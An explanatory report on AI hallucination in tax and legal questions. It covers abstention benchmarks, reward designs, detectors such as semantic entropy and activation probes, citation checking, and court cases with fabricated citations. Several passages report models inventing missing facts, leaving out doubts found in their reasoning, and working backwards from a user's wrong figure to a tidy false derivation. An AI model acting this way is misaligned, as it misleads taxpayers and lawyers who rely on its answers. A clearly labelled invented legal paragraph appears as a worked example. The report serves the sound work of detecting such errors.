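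Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which generate long working before they answer, with the ordinary models their developers had built them from. Reasoning training raised accuracy on problems with an answer but reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects the training had covered. When a problem lacked a necessary fact, the reasoning models often invented one and calculated from it. A tax version of this error would be to assume that the father gave each child $30,000 and report $33,000.

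When the researchers raised one model's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved, but it abstained no more often than before, and less often on some tests. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The reasoning often contained expressions of doubt that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models detect internally that a problem has no solution but still fail to abstain. A model can therefore give a confident answer even when its reasoning or internal activity contains signs of a problem that the user is not told about.

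Questions with false premises remained difficult for these models. The reasoning model o1 did better than GPT-4o on two sets of such questions, though not on the benchmark as a whole. This is some progress over the 2024 legal tests, in which GPT 3.5 and PaLM 2 gave details of dissents that never happened, but the questions differ too much for a direct comparison.

Anthropic's study shows one way a user's mistake can shape a model's answer. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a calculation that it could not do internally and suggested a wrong answer. Claude worked backwards from that answer to find intermediate steps that led to it, then presented them as a calculation. A taxpayer who writes "I make it $36,000, can you check?" could similarly get a tidy derivation of that figure even if it is wrong. The researchers chose this case to illustrate the behaviour and did not measure how common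 it is.

### Scoring abstention on factual questions

*AA-Omniscience* applies the penalty idea to factual questions that do have an answer. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in six fields, including law. A typical law question asks which Arkansas county contained the disputed 79-acre farm in *Loveless v. Diehl* (1963). The models have no search tools and are told in the prompt that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the penalised rule at t = 0.5.

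In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* benchmark, so a model that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led a later run with 44. The current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dates from October 2026 and leaves out questions that had become too easy. Gemini 4 Carbon leads it with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

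The published scores make it possible to work out roughly what each model did with 100 questions:

| Model | Date of test | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36 | 31 | 33 |
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 39 | 49 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October 2026 | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 59 | 5 | 37 |

(The last row adds up to 101 because of rounding.)

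Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model, but when it doesn't get a question right, it gives a wrong answer rather than declining to answer about two times in three. This hallucination rate is about one in nine for Gemini 4 Carbon. Both are strong, recent models, so a model can know a lot without making as many confident errors as Claude Fable 5.1. A model that knows little can also have a low hallucination rate if it often declines to answer. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, but it is outside the top three for accuracy, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. On the earlier version of the test, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%.

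Results for law are harder to use. In November 2025 Claude 4.1 Opus led both in law and overall, but three companies each had the best model in at least one of the six fields, so the overall ranking is a poor guide to any single subject. Artificial Analysis publishes the current law results as a colour map scaled from the worst model to the best, which shows how the models compare but not how many legal questions they get wrong. Many of the questions come from US and British sources, so the benchmark is less informative about German or Chinese law.

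Artificial Analysis now also penalises false statements in a test of longer legal work. Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 gives agents 120 tasks in 24 areas of practice, such as drafting a memo from a set of case documents. Judging models check the work against those documents, and work with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. An agent therefore has a reason to leave out a doubtful claim that the task doesn't require. But if the task requires the claim, leaving it out also loses credit, so the agent may still do best by guessing.

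### Training a model to abstain

A scoring rule can also be used to train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a grader gives each one a reward, and software adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with high rewards more likely. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else teaches the model to guess, for the reason already given. Under a three-way reward, the model does better to abstain whenever its chance of being right is below t.

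Another design has the model state a probability q along with its answer, and rewards it for both. Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

reward = y − (q − y)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected value of this term is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when the stated confidence q equals p. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an expected reward of 0.36, while overstating it as 95% lowers the reward to about 0.24. When q equals p, the expected reward is p², which rises with p. The model therefore earns more by choosing the answer most likely to be right than by giving a bad answer and stating low confidence in it.

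The three-way reward builds one confidence threshold for answering into the model, while a stated probability lets the user decide whether to rely on the answer. An accountant who will look up the figure anyway might want to see an answer with a stated 60% chance of being right, but a taxpayer about to file might not. Kalai and colleagues note that some users ignore low-confidence warnings, and for them it may be safer to withhold the answer.

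Both designs depend on a grader that has the right answer and on training questions that resemble the ones users will ask. A study by Kirichenko and colleagues suggests that the second condition is important. They compared the copies of Tülu 3 that its developers released after each stage of training. The first two stages, which used example answers and then human-style preferences between answers, improved abstention for most kinds of question but worsened it when the facts were incomplete, with a sharp drop in the first stage. The researchers suggest that the training examples contained few such questions. The last stage rewarded only verifiably correct answers, mainly in mathematics, and it reduced abstention, as the incentive argument predicts.

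A model that learns to decline one kind of question may not decline another. A model trained to say "I don't know" about obscure birthdays might still give a firm answer about gift tax to a married donor who hasn't said whether the couple are splitting their gifts. Training for tax would need examples of missing facts, changed thresholds and false premises. It would also need similar questions that can be answered, or the model could learn to refuse anything that mentions tax.

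Instructing a model to be more cautious is cheaper than retraining it. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's question, that described when a model should not give a definite answer. Both ordinary and reasoning models then abstained more often, without a significant increase in unnecessary refusals. The researchers doubt that such a prompt fixes the underlying problem, but a firm that offers a tax chatbot could use one immediately.

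How cautious a model should be depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In the October 2026 figures, Gemini 4 Carbon gives about 9 fewer right answers per 100 questions than Claude Fable 5.1, and 17 fewer wrong ones. If wrong answers do no harm, Claude Fable 5.1 is the better choice. The two models are level when a wrong answer does about half as much harm as a right one does good. When it does three times as much harm as a right one does good, which is the penalty used at t = 0.75, Gemini 4 Carbon scores about 45 and Claude Fable 5.1 about 2. The comparison assumes that neither model would change its behaviour if told about the higher penalty. It also gives every abstention a score of zero, although a reply that directs the taxpayer to the right IRS page is much more useful than a blank.

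## Detecting errors from the model's own answers and internal signals

Most people who ask a model about tax cannot retrain it, so they need a way to decide which answers to check. Several methods can find signs of error without an outside source. A program can ask the model the same question repeatedly and compare the answers, ask it to look for problems in the question, or measure its internal activity as it generates a reply. These methods can rank answers by how likely they are to be wrong, but they cannot establish what the law is.

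### Asking the same question ten times

A model that has not stored a fact reliably will often give different answers to the same question. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this tendency into a measure of how much repeated answers differ in meaning. The calculation has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten, at a temperature of 1.
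2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. A language model judges whether each of two answers implies the other, and if so, they go into one group. "$19,000" and "nineteen thousand dollars" therefore count as the same answer.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups:

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of group c, which the standard version calculates from the model's token probabilities. A simpler version uses the share of answers in each group, so it needs only the text of the answers. It performed about as well.

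Suppose a model answers the question about the 2026 gift tax exclusion ten times:

| Answer | Times given | p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| $19,000 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| $18,000 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| $20,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The semantic entropy is the sum of the last column, about 0.90 nats (the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms). Ten different answers would give about 2.30. The measure reflects only disagreement, so it would also be 0.90 if the model had given the outdated $18,000 six times and the correct figure three times. If the model gives $18,000 all ten times, the semantic entropy is 0 and the measure does not flag the error.

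Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five question sets covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, web searches and simple mathematics. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790. A version that treated every wording as a separate answer scored 0.691, and asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.698.

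The grouping step can treat compatible answers as conflicting. In one example, the model said several times that a television service was launched on 1 October 1998 and once that it was launched in 1998. The software put the full date and the year in different groups, so it flagged a correct answer.

Longer answers need an extra step, because ten versions of a letter of tax advice would differ even if the model had every fact right. Farquhar and colleagues tested such a step on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. Their software split each biography into separate claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. Across the 150 claims, this method detected errors better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

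### How well sampling holds up

Later results were less favourable. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, none of them legal. For question answering, semantic entropy scored 0.59 to 0.66, depending on the model. They sampled five answers instead of ten and included multiple-choice questions, which may explain part of the drop. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the tokens in a single answer are and requires much less computation, scored 0.67 to 0.76. The model's stated confidence scored 0.62 to 0.68.

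Other work also suggests that one answer may contain most of the available signal. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) combined the average and highest uncertainty over the tokens of a single answer into one score. Across eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, the difference in performance between this score and methods that sample repeatedly was not statistically significant.

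Sampling also becomes less sensitive to errors after the first one in an answer. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked claims in long answers from four small Qwen3 models against the web. False claims that directly followed another false claim had 28–34% lower semantic entropy than the first false claim. This is probably because once a model has named an invented court case, the name is part of the context, and the details that follow may vary less. These later errors were also more common, with 10,900 compared with 2,858 first errors. A reader who finds one false claim should therefore check the claims after it, even if the detector did not flag them.

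A model can give varying answers to a legal question without having made a mistake. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, collected 500 disputes from US appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented. For each dispute, they asked each of three models 20 times which side should win. Even at temperature 0, which should make the output nearly constant, Claude 3.5 changed sides on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert reviewed pairs of conflicting answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them; the answers differed in how they weighed the arguments.

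Such variation was a poor sign that the law was unsettled. The models tended to be inconsistent on different questions, with correlations of only 0.12 to 0.18 between them, so most of the variation came from the model rather than the legal dispute. Consistency was also a poor guide to whether an answer matched the court's. Claude 3.5 gave the same answer all 20 times on almost 90% of the questions, yet it agreed with the court only 53% of the time. The judges had also disagreed in these cases, so an answer that differed from the court's was not necessarily a legal error. All three models are now old, and a question with one correct figure, such as the gift tax exclusion, is a fairer test of the method.

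### Solving a tax case and checking its facts

A model can also go wrong because the question lacks a necessary fact or contradicts itself. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) tested this in *Solving Versus Verifying* with 91 short cases on US federal income tax. They made 78 variants by removing a necessary number, such as the taxpayer's income, and 108 by adding a sentence that contradicted the stated marital status, filing status or number of dependants. A language model edited the cases, but the contradictory sentences came from a fixed list, and the researchers reviewed every variant by hand.

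Each model received the relevant statute, the facts and a question about the tax due. It could return only a dollar amount or "null", meaning the facts did not determine the answer. An amount counted as right if it was within 10% of the correct tax, which is a generous margin for a tax return.

In one case, Alice earned $39,212 in 2017 and she and her husband, Bob, filed separate returns, so she owed $6,621. GPT-5 mini still returned $6,621 after the sentence "Alice and Bob file jointly in 2017" was added alongside the statement that they filed separately. When asked in a separate request only whether the facts were complete and consistent, it identified the conflict.

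The four models that were accurate on the original cases returned the original answer on 63–76% of the contradictory ones and declined to answer at most 15% of the time. When asked to check the same facts, they flagged 75–83% of the contradictions.

Sadowski and Chudziak then added the check to the process. If the model reported a contradiction, software replaced its answer with "null". The last column below shows how many percentage points of accuracy the check cost on the original cases:

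| Model | Right on original cases | Declined contradictory cases | Declined with the check | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 96.7% | 1.2% | 77.2% | 5.1 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 93.4% | 14.8% | 77.8% | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6% | 4.6% | 79.9% | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 89.4% | 0.0% | 83.0% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.7% | 7.4% | 70.7% | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.9% | 43.2% | 78.4% | 0.0 |

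This is a large gain for one extra request. The last two models may have had low accuracy partly because the answer format left them no room to write out the calculation, whereas the other four generate reasoning before they answer.

How useful the check would be in practice depends on how often clients contradict themselves. If 50 of a firm's 1,000 cases contained a contradiction, GPT-5 mini would flag about 39 of them at the rates in the study. It would also flag about 52 sound cases, because it wrongly reported a contradiction in 5.5% of the original cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash would catch about 40 of the 50, and it flagged none of the original cases in the study.

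When facts were missing rather than contradictory, the models almost never returned the original answer, and they declined 27–92% of the time. Some of the other replies were still risky, such as the $0 that Qwen3.7-Plus gave in up to 47% of these cases. Sadowski and Chudziak suggest that a missing number stops the calculation, whereas a contradiction lets the model continue with one of two values. They did not examine the models' reasoning to test this.

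The check was much less useful for finding missing facts. On the original cases, the models flagged missing facts 80% of the time, often details such as age or itemised deductions that a strict reader might want. A system that declined whenever the check flagged a missing fact would reject most sound cases, so the researchers acted only on flagged contradictions.

The four accurate models caught 95–97% of contradictions about filing status but only 30–59% of those about dependants. Some of the misses about dependants were defensible, because a child counts as a dependant only if certain conditions are met, so "has a child" and "has no dependants" can both be true.

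Repeating the calculation was a weaker test than checking the facts. Three attempts at each contradictory case produced different answers only 11–35% of the time. However, four of the six models ran at temperature 0, which suppresses variation, so this was not a fair test of semantic entropy.

The study's scope is narrow. The prompt supplied the statute, so the models did not have to recall the law. They could return only a number or "null", while a chatbot might have mentioned the conflict in its reply. Most importantly, the check is for defective facts in the question, not for false beliefs about the law. If a father describes his gifts accurately and the model recalls an exclusion of $18,000, there is no contradiction to find.

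### Reading the model's internal activity

As a model generates an answer, it computes many internal numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on these activations. Researchers label a set of answers as right or wrong, record the activations that accompanied each one, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. The simplest kind computes:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer of the model, w contains a weight for each activation, and b is a constant. σ converts the total into an estimated probability of error between 0 and 1. The model itself does not change, and the extra computation is negligible.

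In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to score every token of a long answer, so that software could highlight a suspect name, date or citation as it appeared. Some of the training questions were about landmark court cases. On Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87, a probe trained together with small additions to the model had 0.90, and a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text had 0.71. These figures cover several subjects, not only law.

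The labels came from Claude 4 Sonnet, which searched the web to check whether each name or date was supported. A human annotator agreed with it on 84% of a sample of 50. In a test with planted errors, the model found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged items. A probe trained on such labels will learn some of their mistakes.

The probes mainly target invented names, dates and citations, so they are better suited to detecting fabricated authorities than misgrounded answers, such as those that cite a real case for the wrong point. They sometimes flagged other false details, such as a fabricated claim in one legal answer that something had happened at a man's home in San Diego.

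Other studies also report high scores for simple probes. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) reached 0.952 on models with about 7 billion parameters, using controlled pairs of examples. More complicated probes did little better. Nearly all of the signal lay in one direction (one weighted combination of the activations), and removing it reduced detection to chance. Li and colleagues found lower scores under more varied conditions. SAPLMA, a well-known supervised probe, scored 0.74 to 0.81 on question answering, which was still better than semantic entropy, but they had trained it on examples from the same datasets they tested it on.

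A probe can score well by learning which kinds of questions the model tends to get wrong, without detecting the errors themselves. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in RAGTruth, a popular dataset. One of its three tasks was to turn structured data into prose, and about 86% of the answers to that task contained hallucinations. A rule that flagged every answer in that task and no others scored 0.71, about the same as the SAPLMA probe. Similarly, a probe trained on tax questions might learn that the model often gets state tax questions wrong, then flag correct and incorrect state tax answers alike.

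When Dubanowska and colleagues trained a simple probe on RAGTruth and tested it on another dataset, its score fell from 0.80 to 0.51, barely better than chance. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that probes trained on medical questions generalised better to a new specialty or a different style of wording than to questions from another exam. A probe trained on bar exam questions might therefore fail on questions from taxpayers, even if both concern the same rules.

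Probes do sometimes transfer between kinds of answer. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on long answers also worked on short ones, though not the other way round. None of these scores is for tax questions, so a firm would have to label a sample of its own tax answers before relying on a probe. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) trains separate probes for the different parts of an academic reference, such as the list of authors. A similar approach might suit court citations, whose parts can also be wrong independently.

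### Errors that never vary

The main objection to these methods is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, define a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that the model repeats, in meaning, in all of 15 further samples. They measured how well detectors could distinguish these errors from right answers, then did the same for errors that varied. The ranges below cover four models and two datasets, one of trivia and one of science questions:

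| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors that never vary |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy mostly scored below 0.5 on errors that never vary, so it tended to rate the wrong answers as safer than the right ones. This follows by definition, because these errors show no variation, while some right answers do. Probes also did worse on these errors, but they kept much of their accuracy.

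Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that their method does not cover consistent errors, such as misconceptions learned from the training text. They argued that arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, made up a large part of the problem. That may have been true of the models they tested, but the proportion of arbitrary errors seems to fall as models grow. Tan and colleagues found that larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. A larger model's errors are therefore more likely to be ones that sampling cannot detect.

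Consistent errors also occur in law. In Feng's Medicaid test, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes gave another state's income limit both times it was asked. Sampling probably works best for obscure facts, where the model has no definite answer to repeat. It probably works worst for recently changed thresholds, because the old figure may be much more common in the training text. A model that gives $18,000 with a probability of 95% will give it ten times in a row about 60% of the time.

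One response is to paraphrase the question and measure disagreement across all the replies. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, and it improved detection on two general datasets. Paraphrasing can help when the model has stored the right figure but one wording leads it to the wrong one. Kim and colleagues found that for 62% of wrong answers, at least one paraphrase or change of settings or instructions produced the right answer. However, for the median question of this kind, only 13–17% of paraphrases did so. At a rate of 15%, five paraphrases would all miss the right answer about 44% of the time, although disagreement among the wrong answers could still reveal a problem.

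Kim and colleagues also added the instruction "If uncertain, say: I don't know" to the set of prompts. Without it, 36% of the wrong answers were what they call confabulations, confident errors that persist across every version of the question. With it, the share fell to 4%, mostly because the model expressed doubt on at least one version. Uncertainty-based detectors missed half of the few remaining confabulations, although the rate varied widely between methods. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" differently, for errors that change from one sample to the next.

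The model's raw scores may also contain information that its probabilities don't. For example, adding 10 to the score of every possible next token would leave the probabilities the same, because they depend only on the differences between scores. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) use the raw scores instead of probabilities and report better detection where semantic entropy fails. Kim and colleagues similarly found that internal signals were the best uncertainty signals for detecting persistent errors, and the wording of the answer was the worst.

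The most direct way to address self-consistent errors is to use a second model. When Qwen2.5-14B made such an error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues therefore gave the first model's answer to a second model, trained a probe on the second model's activations, and combined its score with that of a probe on the first model. For probes trained on the other dataset, this raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88. In one comparison, much larger second models gave the best results, and the first model's own probe added little or nothing. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having a more knowledgeable model read the answer.

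The 9.6% figure comes from trivia and science questions and may be too optimistic for tax. Models from different companies are probably trained on many of the same web pages, so they may give the same outdated threshold. If Congress or the IRS changes a figure after both models' training cutoffs, the new figure won't be in either model's training data, and agreement between them would not be evidence that the answer is current.

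### Cost, access and blind spots

The best choice of method depends partly on what a user can see of the model:

| Method | Access needed | Extra cost per answer | Errors it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, by counting answers | Text only | Several more answers, plus the grouping | A wrong figure repeated every time |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities of the generated tokens | Almost none | A wrong figure with a high probability |
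| Checking the facts for contradictions | Text only | One more request | Any error about the law itself |
| Probe | Activations, and labelled answers for training | Almost none | Errors in questions unlike its training data |
| Probe on a second model | The second model's activations, and labelled answers | One reading by the second model | Errors that both models share |

Sampling several answers is cheap for a one-line question but expensive for tax research. At Claude Fable 5.1's average cost per question in Tax Agent Bench, nine more answers would cost almost $120, not including the cost of comparing their meaning. A probe is cheap to run, but training it requires enough labelled answers, and tax answers may need an expert to label them.

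Customers of commercial models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 normally cannot see the models' activations. They could still run the answer through an open model and apply a probe to that model's activations, as in Tan and colleagues' method. Obeso and colleagues also found that probes trained on one model could detect errors in text from other models.

The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) concludes that no single type of detector works well everywhere and recommends combining them. A combination helps most when its parts miss different errors. Semantic entropy and token probabilities can both miss an outdated threshold that the model gives with high probability, so combining those two may add little. Someone with access only to a chat window can repeat the question in separate conversations, reword it, and ask the model to check the facts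 for contradictions. If every reply still gives the outdated $18,000 threshold for 2026, only checking an outside source will reveal the error.

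## Checking answers against the law

An outside source can expose an outdated threshold that a model repeats every time, but a tax answer can also go wrong in places that a quick look at the source will not reveal. Suppose a married father gives $30,000 in cash to each of two adult daughters in 2026. He also puts $30,000 into a trust for his 25-year-old son, who cannot touch the money until he turns 30. The couple elect to split the gifts, and a model produces this invented answer:

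> Section 2503(b) excludes the first $18,000 that each spouse gives to each child in 2026. Section 2503(c) applies the exclusion to gifts in trust, as the Tax Court confirmed in *Tefel v. Commissioner*, 118 T.C. 324 (2002). Each spouse counts as giving $15,000 per child, so none of the money is taxable and each spouse has $9,000 of exclusion left. Under IRS guidance, couples who split gifts need no return if each half is below the exclusion.

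### Five checks on one paragraph

It makes sense to start with the cheapest check, since nobody needs to interpret a case that does not exist.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does each authority exist? | The statute and the guidance do, but *Tefel* does not |
| Is it in force for 2026? | The subsections are, but $18,000 is the 2024 amount |
| Does it say what the answer claims? | No: the IRS guidance tells couples who split a gift to file a return |
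| Does it apply to these facts? | Section 2503(c) covers only recipients under 21 |
| Is the sum right? | 3 × ($18,000 − $15,000) is $9,000, so the arithmetic is right |

The gifts to the daughters are within the exclusion, but the gift to the son is a future interest, which the exclusion does not cover. Each spouse has therefore made $15,000 of taxable gifts, though a lifetime exemption may mean that no tax is due. Checking the arithmetic would not have caught the error in the paragraph, because the subtraction is correct and only the inputs are wrong.

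Software is good at checking whether a cited authority exists. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes Citation Lookup, a free tool from the US non-profit Free Law Project. A version for developers checks every citation in a document against more than 18 million in the organisation's database and flags any it cannot find. Hicks gives no error rate, and gaps in a database can make real authorities look invented, as in Ovcharov's Ukrainian test. A failed search is therefore a reason to look elsewhere before calling a citation fake.

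Lawyers check whether a real case is still good law with a citator, which records whether later courts have overturned or weakened it. The established citators require a subscription. Free Law Project is testing a free one against a set of examples built with more than 80 volunteer legal experts. A table of amounts by year would catch the $18,000 error, but a citator would not, because no court overturned that figure.

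Checking whether a source supports a claim is harder to automate. Neither Citation Lookup nor Tax Agent Bench's citation score checks this. A language model with a search tool can, with mixed results. Suppose a memo contains 100 names, dates and citations, 10 of them wrong. At its measured accuracy, the checker that Obeso and colleagues used in 2025 would flag about 8 of the errors and 14 correct items. A reader who checked only the flagged items would check 22 instead of 100 but miss about 2 errors. LexAgentHallu's 2026 judging model, which looked for a wider range of legal errors, disagreed with human experts on about one in eight of its decisions.

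Models are weaker at judging whether the law produces the claimed result on particular facts. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested this with 36 known US tax-avoidance strategies. Tax lawyers wrote out the steps and the legal texts behind each strategy, then changed one step so that the strategy clearly failed. An expert would have rejected all the broken strategies, but when asked whether they were at least potentially viable, o3 accepted 12, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 14 and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 20.

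The models often assumed extra facts that would make a broken strategy work. In the gift example, a model might assume that the son can withdraw the money straight away, which could bring the gift within the exclusion. No model called any broken strategy "correct" when asked the stricter question, but the lawyers had kept rewording the changed steps until none did. All three models are from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

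Expert review is expensive. Each strategy took the lawyers at least nine hours to write and verify, and many such specialists charge more than $1,000 an hour. It makes sense to have software do the lookups and arithmetic, so that experts can concentrate on what the sources mean and whether they apply to the facts.

### Invented authorities in tax courts

Courts have caught invented tax cases with simple searches. In December 2023, the UK's First-tier Tribunal decided *Harber v HMRC*, Felicity Harber's appeal against a penalty for not telling HMRC, the UK tax authority, that she owed capital gains tax on a property. She gave the tribunal summaries of nine supposed earlier decisions in which taxpayers had successfully argued that they had a reasonable excuse.

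HMRC's representative could not find any of the nine cases on the tribunal's website, and the tribunal's own searches also failed. The summaries contained other signs that the cases were fake, including the American spelling "favor" and repeated phrases. One summary resembled a real case about a taxpayer called Baker, but Baker had lost the real case. Harber asked how the tribunal could be sure that HMRC's cases were genuine. The tribunal answered that HMRC had supplied the full judgments, which were also on public websites. It accepted that Harber had not known the cases were fake, but dismissed the appeal because there was no reasonable excuse.

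A US Tax Court judge, Holmes (2026), in *Clinco v. Commissioner*, checked citations by volume and page. A lawyer had argued that an IRS notice of unpaid tax was invalid without a signature in ink, and had cited four cases. Holmes concluded that three of them appeared to be AI hallucinations, including the *Tefel* citation borrowed for the gift example:

| Citation in the lawyer's brief | What that page contains |
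|---|---|
| *Cacchillo v. Commissioner*, 130 T.C. 132 | Part of *Porter*, on how courts review a different kind of claim |
| *Miller v. Commissioner*, 57 T.C. 440 | Part of *Winfield Manufacturing*, which mentions no such notice |
| *Tefel v. Commissioner*, 118 T.C. 324 | Part of *Hillman*, on management fees |

Searching by name alone could have misled the court about *Miller*, because a real case of that name exists under a different reference. That case mentions a notice only in passing and does not discuss the formal requirements.

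The government's lawyers had listed the doubtful citations in their brief. The taxpayers' lawyer did not explain them in his reply and listed *Cacchillo* again. Holmes could not be certain that the lawyer had used AI, and imposed no sanction beyond the embarrassment. Removing the fake cases did not settle the legal question, so Holmes had to turn to real appeals court decisions, which hold that even an unsigned notice is valid.

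Other tax disputes have involved invented cases. According to City AM's *Tax judge criticises ‘fabricated AI cases’ cited in appeal against HMRC*, a former restaurateur used them in a £51,000 dispute and lost. California Courts Newsroom's *California Tax Tribunal Mulls AI Rules as Fake Citations Surface* (2026) reports that the state's Office of Tax Appeals addressed the problem in an opinion for the first time in July. An IRS motion in the Tax Court also contained AI-generated citations to nonexistent cases, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Katherine Jordan Quoted on AI Misuse in U.S. Tax Court*.

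### What the count of court cases misses

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, keeps the best-known list of such decisions. Robert (2026) reported in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* on 23 November 2026 that it contained 2,334 cases. Most involve people representing themselves, but according to Hicks, more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

The quarterly count has fallen during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and does not consider hallucinations a major problem in court. That explanation is plausible, but the count could also have fallen because lawyers are checking more carefully or because some recent decisions have not reached the list yet. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that legal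 hallucination rates do not fall consistently from one GPT model to the next. It also finds that newer models cite more cases per document, including less familiar ones that take longer to verify.

Charlotin includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so the list leaves out fakes that nobody noticed and most tax advice, which never reaches a court. A taxpayer who follows the gift tax paragraph and files no return will not appear in the list. Lee (2026) counts suspected as well as confirmed UK cases in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*.

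The undercount is probably worse for subtle errors, such as a real case cited for the wrong point, because an opponent or judge has to read the case to notice. Even then, the court may blame a careless lawyer, since people misread cases too. The list does have categories for false quotations, misrepresented cases and outdated law. Its entry for *UK and R (Munir)*, a 2025 immigration case, records one invented case and four misrepresented ones. Perhaps the invented case prompted someone to read the others. A brief with four misrepresented cases and no invented one would be less likely to attract attention, so a fall in the count could mean only that errors have become harder to spot.

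### Turning the statute into a program

Researchers can check how a model applies the law by writing the law as a program, running it on the same facts and comparing the results. Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2020) did this for nine sections of the US tax code in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering*, editing the sections slightly to remove ambiguity. They also wrote 376 short cases, 100 of which ask how much tax someone owes. The collection is called SARA.

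They translated the statutes and cases by hand into Prolog, a language in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer searches for an answer that follows from them. Here is a small Prolog program for the father's half of the gifts:

```prolog
exclusion(2026, 19000).

gift(father, anna, 15000, 2026, present).
gift(father, beth, 15000, 2026, present).
gift(father, carl, 15000, 2026, future).

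taxable(Donor, Child, Year, T) :-
    gift(Donor, Child, Amount, Year, present),
    exclusion(Year, E),
    T is max(0, Amount - E).
taxable(Donor, Child, Year, Amount) :-
    gift(Donor, Child, Amount, Year, future).
```

The first rule subtracts the exclusion from a present gift, and the second makes a future interest fully taxable. The program gives $0 for each daughter and $15,000 for the son. The model's paragraph gave $0 for all three, so the two answers differ only on the trust. For a cash gift in 2027, the program would return no answer because it contains no exclusion for that year.

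The program and the model can agree and both be wrong. If whoever entered the facts marked the son's gift as "present", the program would also give $0. The program lacks the exception in section 2503(c), so it could wrongly tax a gift in trust for a 12-year-old. If its first line gave the 2024 exclusion by mistake, these three results would be unchanged, because $15,000 is below both years' exclusions. The error would show up only with a larger gift.

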